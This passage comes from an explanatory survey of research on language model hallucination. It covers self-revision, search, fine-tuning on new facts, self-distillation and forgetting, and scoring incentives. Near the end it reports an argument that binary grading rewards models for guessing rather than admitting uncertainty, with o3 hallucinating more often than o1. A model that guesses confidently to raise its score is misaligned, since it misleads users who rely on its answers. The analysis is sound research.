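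The puzzles include everything needed to check a solution, but most factual questions do not. A model can use the prompt to check whether a planned visit fits the museum's stated opening hours, but not whether those hours are correct.

A model's starting accuracy also affects whether reviewing pays. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − A) × R − A × H

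where A is the share of first answers that are right, R is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. Llama 3.1 8B began with only 17.4% of GSM8K problems right. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, or about 26 percentage points. If a model with the same two rates began at 90%, it would lose about 14 points, because it would have many more right answers to spoil. The break-even point is about 65%.

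Zhang tested 29 open models, though not every model on every task. Revising answers lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Revision can therefore be worthwhile, but it is a poor default for a model that is usually right.

Models that reason at length may already do some of this before they answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in open models' reasoning and found that the models often corrected them within the same response. However, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models' final accuracy depended mostly on the first answer in their reasoning, so their later reflection changed less than its length suggests.

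Outside feedback may help partly because it is labelled as coming from outside the model. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked it to check the work. In other trials, they repeated the wrong step as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. GPT-4o explicitly rejected the error 40% of the time when it appeared only in its own reasoning and 90% of the time when a user's message repeated it. These figures come from 30 maths problems, but most of the other models showed a similar pattern.

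The label mainly affected whether models pointed out the error. Final answers did not improve, because the models often worked out the right number without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues also found that models accepted the outside version of a wrong claim at most 3.3% of the time by default, but a single instruction to trust it removed this resistance. Telling a model to rely on search results is therefore likely to make it rely on wrong ones too.

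### A planner that waits for agreement

Many plans are too risky to test by carrying them out. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) presents a system for one such case, restoring a computer network after an attack. Recovery takes several actions, such as isolating a server, preserving evidence and restoring services, which the system recommends to a human operator one at a time.

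They count an action as hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time to finish the recovery, assuming every later action is the best available. An example is repairing a flaw the network does not have, and recommending that repair implies a false claim about the network. But the definition also covers actions that are merely useless, so it measures something different from false statements.

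The system chooses each action as follows.

1. The language model proposes N candidate actions.
2. For each candidate i, the model predicts Tᵢ, the time that recovery would still take afterwards.
3. A program calculates how closely the predictions agree, using λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σᵢ(Tᵢ − T̄)²), where T̄ is their average and β sets how sharply disagreement lowers the score.
4. If λ is above a threshold γ, the system recommends the candidate with the shortest predicted time. If λ is equal to γ or below it, the system abstains.
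5. After abstaining, the system gets outside feedback on the action it would have recommended. It might try the action in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The feedback goes into the prompt, and the model proposes new candidates.

The score λ is 1 when all the predictions are the same and approaches 0 as they move apart. Hammar and colleagues used three candidates, with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the model predicts that 10, 12 and 11 more actions will be needed. The average squared distance from the mean is 2/3, so λ is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. This is below γ, so the system abstains. Predictions of 10, 10 and 11 give a λ of about 0.82, which is also below γ. If the predictions are whole numbers, the system therefore acts only when all three are identical.

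Agreement is an imperfect sign that an action will work. The model could make the same mistake three times, and the system would act on it. The system would also abstain if one candidate were much better than the other two, which is when choosing well matters most.

Hammar and colleagues set the threshold using 100 sets of candidates from which the system would have chosen a hallucinated action if it had never abstained. They ranked these bad sets from the lowest λ to the highest. For n sets and a tolerated rate κ, the threshold is the value of λ at position

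⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, this is 95.95 rounded up, so the threshold is the 96th value. A new bad set then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above it.

The proof assumes that the new set and the 100 earlier ones are independent draws from the same distribution. An unfamiliar kind of attack could break that assumption, and so could feedback, because it changes the prompt the model uses to produce its next candidates. Each new round also gives a bad set another chance to pass.

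The guarantee limits how often bad sets pass, but not the share of recommended actions that are bad. Suppose the system considers 100 bad sets and 100 good ones, and five bad sets pass. If every good set passes, about 5% of its recommendations are hallucinated. If only ten good sets pass, a third are. The guarantee would hold even if λ were a random number, because the threshold would still block about 95% of bad sets, along with about 95% of good ones. Experiments are needed to show whether agreement separates good actions from bad ones.

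A second theorem, about learning from feedback, limits regret, the total amount by which the model's choices fall short of the best ones. After K rounds, regret is at most C√(|A| K ln K), where |A| is the number of possible actions and C is a constant. This bound grows more slowly than K, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. But the proof assumes that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the feedback so far, which is a very strong assumption about a language model. It also assumes that feedback is an unbiased numerical measure of the time saved, whereas the experiments used written explanations.

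Hammar and colleagues tested the system on 25 incidents from four public datasets. The system used a 14-billion-parameter model that they had previously fine-tuned for this kind of work. Recovery took 12.02 actions on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models used without the system. Fine-tuning may account for some of this difference.

Removing parts of the system gives better evidence about the method. Without abstention, the average probability of a hallucinated action rose from 0.02 to 0.06. Removing both the predictions and the feedback increased the number of actions needed for recovery from 12 to 21. The system requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. The feedback explained why an action would or would not work, so these results show that good explanations help. A digital twin that reported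 only what happened might help less.

### HalluHard: the same models with and without search

Most factual questions have no simulator, and the usual check is a web search. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much web search helps in *HalluHard*, a test of long conversations. The test has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model writes two follow-up questions for each, and the instructions tell the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

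An automatic judge then searches for the cited source and reads its full text where possible, including PDF files. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead marks a whole answer as hallucinated if its code tries to install, import or call something that does not exist. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

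| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT's by more than a quarter. Without search, the models had to produce citations from memory, and a true claim with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination here, so the very high rates without search do not mean that most of their claims were false. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

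Search did not help Claude with programming or GPT with legal cases. The small increases could be chance, but neither model came close to the improvement it made on research questions. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports a larger contrast, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 30.6% from memory and 73.2% with search. But those scores come from separate tests, so *HalluHard* gives a cleaner comparison.

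### Errors that remain after a search

A search engine may return the wrong page, such as one about a museum of the same name in another town. Searching can also make answers worse. When Gou and colleagues had ChatGPT search while it reasoned, it answered 63.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 72.9% when it reasoned without searching. They did not separate errors caused by bad pages from errors caused by misreading.

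The model may also find the right page but misread it or see too little of it. A 400-character excerpt could include the museum's Tuesday hours but leave out the next sentence, which says the museum is closed for repairs. Models can read short, relevant texts very accurately. When Hu and colleagues supplied profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared. Finding the relevant passage in a long source is harder.

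Finally, a real source may not support the claim attached to it. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but adds that the test's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would miss this error.

Search was much better at preventing false references than unsupported claims. On research questions, it reduced the share of GPT's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's unsupported claims fell much further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. They also found that GPT cited more research papers and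 Claude more encyclopedic pages. Claude's sources were therefore easier to open, which probably explains much of the gap between the two models.

A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Using a separate set of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess when asked about obscure real papers and artworks, and were more likely to abstain when asked about invented ones. The researchers suggest that a few traces of a real work in the training data are enough to make a model guess. If so, a model that decides for itself when to search may not do so when asked about obscure real works.

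Mistakes can also persist within a conversation, because the model's earlier answers stay in the prompt. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the false references in the first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. Hallucination rates rose over the three answers in every subject except programming, where follow-up questions usually narrowed the task.

### After the conversation ends

A search result or test report, like a visitor's correction, helps only while it remains in the prompt. In Hammar and colleagues' experiments, the planner's regret levelled off after about eight rounds of feedback, which suggests it was by then choosing nearly the best action. But if the next incident began with a fresh prompt, the model would be as likely as before to propose the same useless repair, unless an operator had stored the feedback or a developer had trained the model on it.

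## Fine-tuning a model on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on a new fact can make it get other facts wrong. For example, after learning one museum's new opening hours, a model may give the wrong hours for another museum, even though it gave the right ones before.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the common suspicion that training a model to give answers its pretraining doesn't support may teach it to give unsupported answers in general.

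### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To test which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then sorted each fact using the resulting 170 answers.

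| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some sampled answers right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
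| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions outside those sets. The models learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. At that point the Unknown facts had lowered accuracy almost not at all. After 50 passes the models had learned all the Unknown facts, and accuracy had dropped more in models trained on a larger share of them.

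A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the whole training set made up of Known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for Unknown examples. If half the set is Unknown, a model that has learned only the Known half should score about 40.6%, and learning the Unknown half should lower this to 36.4%. The measured score for such a set fell by about the same amount, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

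Longer training also lowered accuracy on questions the model could reliably answer before fine-tuning. When the training set contained only Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Stopping early avoids most of this harm, but only because the model doesn't learn the new facts. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model stopped early. The change led to far fewer wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones, but the model again learned none of the new facts.

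### New facts, known facts and held-out facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (April 2026) asked in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* whether a model could learn new facts without this damage. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, which excludes made-up answers about things the model never knew.

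They divided their questions into three groups:

- **Known:** 8,000 HighlyKnown facts in the training set, which teach the model the question-and-answer format without telling it anything new.
- **Unknown:** 8,000 Unknown facts in the training set, which show how well the model learns new facts.
- **Held-out:** other HighlyKnown facts of the same types, which the model never sees in training and which show how much it forgets.

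The questions covered four types of fact, including the country a place is in and the language of a book. The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

During the first pass or two, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. In a control run without any Unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8%, so the new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the fall. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 percentage points below their own control runs.

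Accuracy fell more on facts that the model only partly knew. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, it dropped from about 64% to 43%. For WeaklyKnown facts, however, the control run caused the largest drop, from around 16% to under 5%, so training only on facts a model knows well can also do some harm.

The model also went from knowing none of the 8,000 new facts to answering 94.6% of them correctly, so these results don't mean that it gave more false answers overall. Whether a user would be better off depends on how much they ask about the new facts rather than the old ones.

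Kaplan and colleagues next trained only some of the weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. The feed-forward layers seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge.

| Weights updated | Unknown facts learned | Known facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
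| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no Unknown facts in training | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Updating only the attention layers taught the model the format and preserved its old knowledge, but it learned almost no new facts. This would suit a developer who wants to change a chatbot's style without changing its knowledge. Forgetting probably depends less on which layers are updated than on how much the model learns. When the researchers updated smaller groups of weights, forgetting generally rose with the number of new facts learned. In the larger models, updating all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one set of weights in each attention layer.

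### Keeping the model close to an earlier copy

For developers who do want the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on the Known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training on both the Known and the Unknown facts. The saved copy served as a teacher, and training penalised the model for moving away from the teacher's predictions:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θᵢ)

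Here θ stands for the weights in training and θᵢ for the frozen weights of the copy saved after i passes. L_task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. L_distill measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the teacher's, and λ sets how much that counts. The distillation term is

L_distill = average over (x, y) in the batch of (τ² / |M(y)|) × Σⱼ KL(softmax(z_θᵢ,ⱼ / τ) ‖ softmax(z_θ,ⱼ / τ))

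The batch consists of training questions x with their answers y. M(y) is the set of non-padding token positions, and the sum runs over each position j in it. At each position, z is the list of raw scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Lowering the temperature τ below 1 puts more weight on the most likely tokens, and the factor τ² compensates for the temperature's effect on the size of the updates. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

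KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P × log(P / Q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to Italy and 0.1 to Greece, and the model being trained assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37.

A model can learn a new answer even when training penalises it for departing from the old one, as a simplified case with λ and τ both equal to 1 shows. Suppose a new fact places an invented town in Greece, and the teacher's probabilities were 0.6 for Italy, 0.3 for Spain and 0.1 for Greece. The combined loss is lowest halfway between these probabilities and complete certainty about Greece, which gives Greece 0.55, Italy 0.30 and Spain 0.15. Greece is now the model's most likely answer, but raising its probability further would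 increase the loss, and Italy is still twice as likely as Spain.

With self-distillation, held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the Unknown facts. Four methods that limit changes to the weights themselves did much worse, with held-out accuracy between 80.4% and 83.4% at their best settings.

The researchers also tried the method on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They trained on 15,000 examples and used another model to judge how often the fine-tuned model gave better responses than a reference.

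| Training on Alpaca | Preferred responses | Held-out facts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The benefit is smaller here than in the main experiment. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that ordinary fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, but it lost only 2.6 points from its own starting point, or about six of the 229 test questions. Self-distillation's small lead in preferred responses could easily be due to chance.

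### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. The model may learn to answer whether or not it has any basis for an answer. Its capacity may be limited, so that new facts replace old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly.

Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the habit explanation. In their experiments, learning Unknown facts also lowered accuracy on question types absent from the training set. For example, training a model on where one thing is located could cause it to answer incorrectly about who founded another.

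To compare the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a general habit of guessing, or simply from limited capacity, both kinds of name should cause it equally.

The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. Its held-out accuracy fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by no more than 4 points with random identifiers at any scale. Replacing the real countries with invented ones hardly changed these results, so the names of the places mattered much more than the answers.

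The researchers then made some names partly random. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
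| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain this pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as an associative memory, which pairs a vector for each subject (its key, k) with a vector for its answer (u). Training on a new fact changes the scores of answers about an old subject by

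change in the score of y = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the size of the training step, y is any possible answer, a is the new fact's answer, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two vectors point in similar directions. The last factor therefore determines which old facts a new one disturbs.

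Suppose that when asked for Milan's country, the model gives Italy a score of 5.0 and Greece 4.0, so it correctly answers Italy. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 2.0. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have a similarity of 0.71, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.42, to 5.42. Assuming Italy's score stays the same, the model now places Milan in Greece. If a random identifier replaced the name Bergadena and its key had a similarity of 0.45 to Milan's, Greece's score for Milan would rise by only 0.90, to 4.90, and the model would still answer Italy.

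The account correctly predicts the order of the four conditions, but not the size of the effect. In the full version, the disturbance depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the old subject. The figures in the table imply that a million random identifiers should do about as much damage as 400,000 name-like places, far more than the experiment found. Kaplan and colleagues claim only to predict the order.

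The self-distillation experiments also support the interference explanation. During ordinary training on name-like places, the model's internal vectors for held-out places drifted by about 11%. The drift levelled off near 5% with either self-distillation or random identifiers. Self-distillation worked just as well when it constrained only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, but constraining 76 random tokens gave no protection. The model's ranking of plausible answers seems to be what needs protecting.

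Weaker versions of the other two explanations remain possible. A model could learn to guess only about things that resemble the new places in its training data, which would produce much the same pattern. The held-out questions also cover only facts that the model knew, so they can't show whether it guesses more often about things it doesn't know. Capacity may not have been the limit here, since recording which of about 200 countries each of a million places belongs to takes only around 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. But *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a minimum amount of forgetting that comes from limited capacity. Interference is the best explanation of the forgetting in these experiments, though a model that learned much more might also run out of capacity.

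### Why on-policy training forgets less

Self-distillation limits changes in a model's predictions, and reinforcement learning seems to do something similar without being designed to. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reward was for success at the task, not for factual accuracy in general. When the two methods reached similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their other abilities.

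The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

average over prompts x of KL(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here π₀ and π are the original and trained models' probabilities for their possible outputs. This quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images, and 71% in language models. The size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, which fits the failure of weight limits in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison.

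The image experiment shows why the two methods differ. A small network classified handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting a digit, and any digit of the correct parity counted as correct. Suppose for one even image it gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "6" 0.19, "0" 0.01 and the odd digits 0.30 in total. Reinforcement learning rewards the even answers the network already produces. If it removes the odd ones and rescales the rest, "4" rises to about 0.71 and "6" to 0.27. A supervised data set might instead label every even image "0". Both networks would be fully accurate, but the supervised network's probabilities would be much further from the original ones.

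The difference came from training on the model's own answers (on-policy data), not from the way reinforcement learning also pushes models away from wrong answers. When the researchers trained a model only on its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

On-policy data is not strictly necessary, however, because staying close to the earlier predictions was enough in two off-policy cases. When the researchers trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to change its predictions as little as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation is also off-policy, since it trains on fixed answers.

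On-policy training has difficulty with new facts because a reward can't reinforce an answer that the model almost never produces. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given a good answer or a relevant text. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. For example, if the student writes that a museum opens at nine, a teacher with the museum's page will give "ten" a higher probability at that point, so training makes the student more likely to write "ten".

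They tested this on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for the model to have seen. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | All details correct | Some correct information, nothing false | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
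| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Right article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column comes closest to measuring hallucination, and self-distillation did as well on it as putting the article in the prompt. But that column covers only answers about the new facts. For older knowledge, the researchers relied on general tests of reasoning and knowledge, where scores fell much less after self-distillation than after supervised fine-tuning.

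The method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, and it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was less able to use the material given to the teacher. Student models also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest extending the method to learn from users' conversations.

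### One update after another

A developer who keeps a model current has to repeat this process many times. Kaplan and colleagues' model kept about 98% of its peak held-out accuracy with self-distillation and 84% without. If twenty updates each had the same independent effect, the model would keep about 67% with self-distillation and 3% without. This is only a rough estimate, because real losses could well overlap or level off. Kaplan and colleagues did not test a series of updates. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a series of only three, which taught skills rather than facts, and their model kept each skill as it learned the next.

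O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts, one at a time, starting each update from the weights the previous one produced. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Afterwards, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen facts.

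| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on one repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy self-distillation | 13% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 27–31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 24 varied examples | 46% |

On-policy training again forgot less than off-policy training when both used self-distillation. But supervised fine-tuning on varied examples, such as rewordings and questions with answers, did better than either. Even with the best method, the model forgot more than half of the answers after only twenty facts, so low forgetting in a single run is weak evidence of low forgetting over a long series of runs.

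In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. Its recall of the first fact depended more on how it learned the later facts than on how it had learned the first. After learning the later facts from repeated statements, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, however it had learned that fact. After learning them from varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. Repeated statements also changed the model's weights more, which may account for part of the difference.

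Among facts that the model could no longer use at all after training on repeated statements, about 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet it still gave the original statements a much higher probability than before it learned them. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the old facts may still be in the weights, but that the model produces newer ones instead. A user who asked about Zorvathine might then get a hallucination in which the model confidently gives the answer to a different question.

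Longer series of new facts also damage knowledge from pretraining. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to models with 1.3 billion parameters. Scores on a separate set of factual questions fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added weights. The score fell by 11% when they used a model with a built-in table of a million memory slots and updated, for each new fact, only the 500 or so slots that the model used heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. This is good evidence that keeping new facts apart from old ones reduces the damage, although the method requires a model built with such a table.

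Self-distillation can also become unstable when a model is trained on several subjects in turn. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, one after another. They compared a common form of reinforcement learning with on-policy self-distillation from a teacher that saw feedback. Self-distillation was better at first, scoring 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7% for reinforcement learning. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version whose teacher kept changing along with the student collapsed almost completely after the third subject. Reinforcement learning ended above the starting level in every category.

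These tests measured skills, not false statements directly, but they show that on-policy data is not enough to prevent forgetting. A teacher that copies the student's latest weights also copies its mistakes, and training then reinforces them. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this within a single run by freezing the teacher. Over a long series of runs, a frozen teacher would go out of date, and a developer would have to decide when to replace it.

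Developers can also mix old training data with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. It also notes that a language model can generate text resembling its own pretraining data, which could help developers who no longer have the original data.

Far more facts change in practice than in most of these experiments. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) collected more than 500,000 questions from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024 and arranged them in eight successive batches. Methods for editing individual facts in a model's weights performed poorly at that scale. Continual fine-tuning could do better when the researchers combined the weights of different versions of the model. Looking the facts up, without changing the weights, could also do better.

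## Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers or checked claims

On-policy training tends to preserve what a model already knows, but whether it makes the model more truthful depends on what the reward measures. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for training the same model. When another model scored each answer for general quality, the share of false claims in the trained model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. When the score depended on whether web pages contradicted the answer, the share fell to 37.5%.

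### When a guess is worth making

In earlier work, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues put a lower limit on the errors that pretraining leaves behind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they ask why later training doesn't remove those errors, and they compare language models to students taking an exam.

Suppose an exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on this exam even a random guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

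Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

which is above zero only if

p > k / (1 + k)

An examiner who wants students to answer only when they are more than t confident can set t = k / (1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

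The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who compete on such tests end up favouring models that guess, and that a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh this. Search tools don't remove the incentive either, because a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

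They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily will do best under some penalties and a more cautious one under others.

Kalai and colleagues did not test this argument about incentives by training models under different scoring rules. But the same arithmetic applies to the reward in reinforcement learning, where other researchers have run experiments.

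### Rewarding only the final answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Much of their reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming problems, and the reward is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI (April 2025) published a system card, a report on a model's training and safety tests, for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The card compared them with the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

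| Model | PersonQA, right | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims than o1, so it got more right and more wrong. The figures appear to be shares of all the questions, in which case o1 left about 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 about 8%. o3 scores higher when errors carry no penalty, but it scores lower than o1 if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.7 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 41%.

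The scoring argument predicts this pattern, but the figures don't show that the reward caused it. OpenAI trained both models with reinforcement learning and said the cause needed more research.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, blamed reinforcement learning more directly for hallucination. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which was trained without the same large-scale reinforcement learning. R1 gave fewer truthful answers than V3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions (45.2% against 53.0%). It also chose the correct one of two answers less often on HaluEval (51.8% against 70.6%). Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found the same pattern in long answers, where search results supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's.

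Reasoning models don't always do worse, however. In Li and Ng's results, o1 scored better than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning, on all three hallucination tests. Some of the worst scores came from small models that had learned to imitate R1's written reasoning through supervised fine-tuning, so their errors are not evidence about the effects of rewards.

Li and Ng also give a mathematical account of why rewarding only the final answer might cause hallucination. If a model finds the right answer with probability p, a fraction 1 − p of its attempts earn nothing and, in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, teach it nothing. Relative to its average size, the variation in the update is

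√((1 − p) / p)

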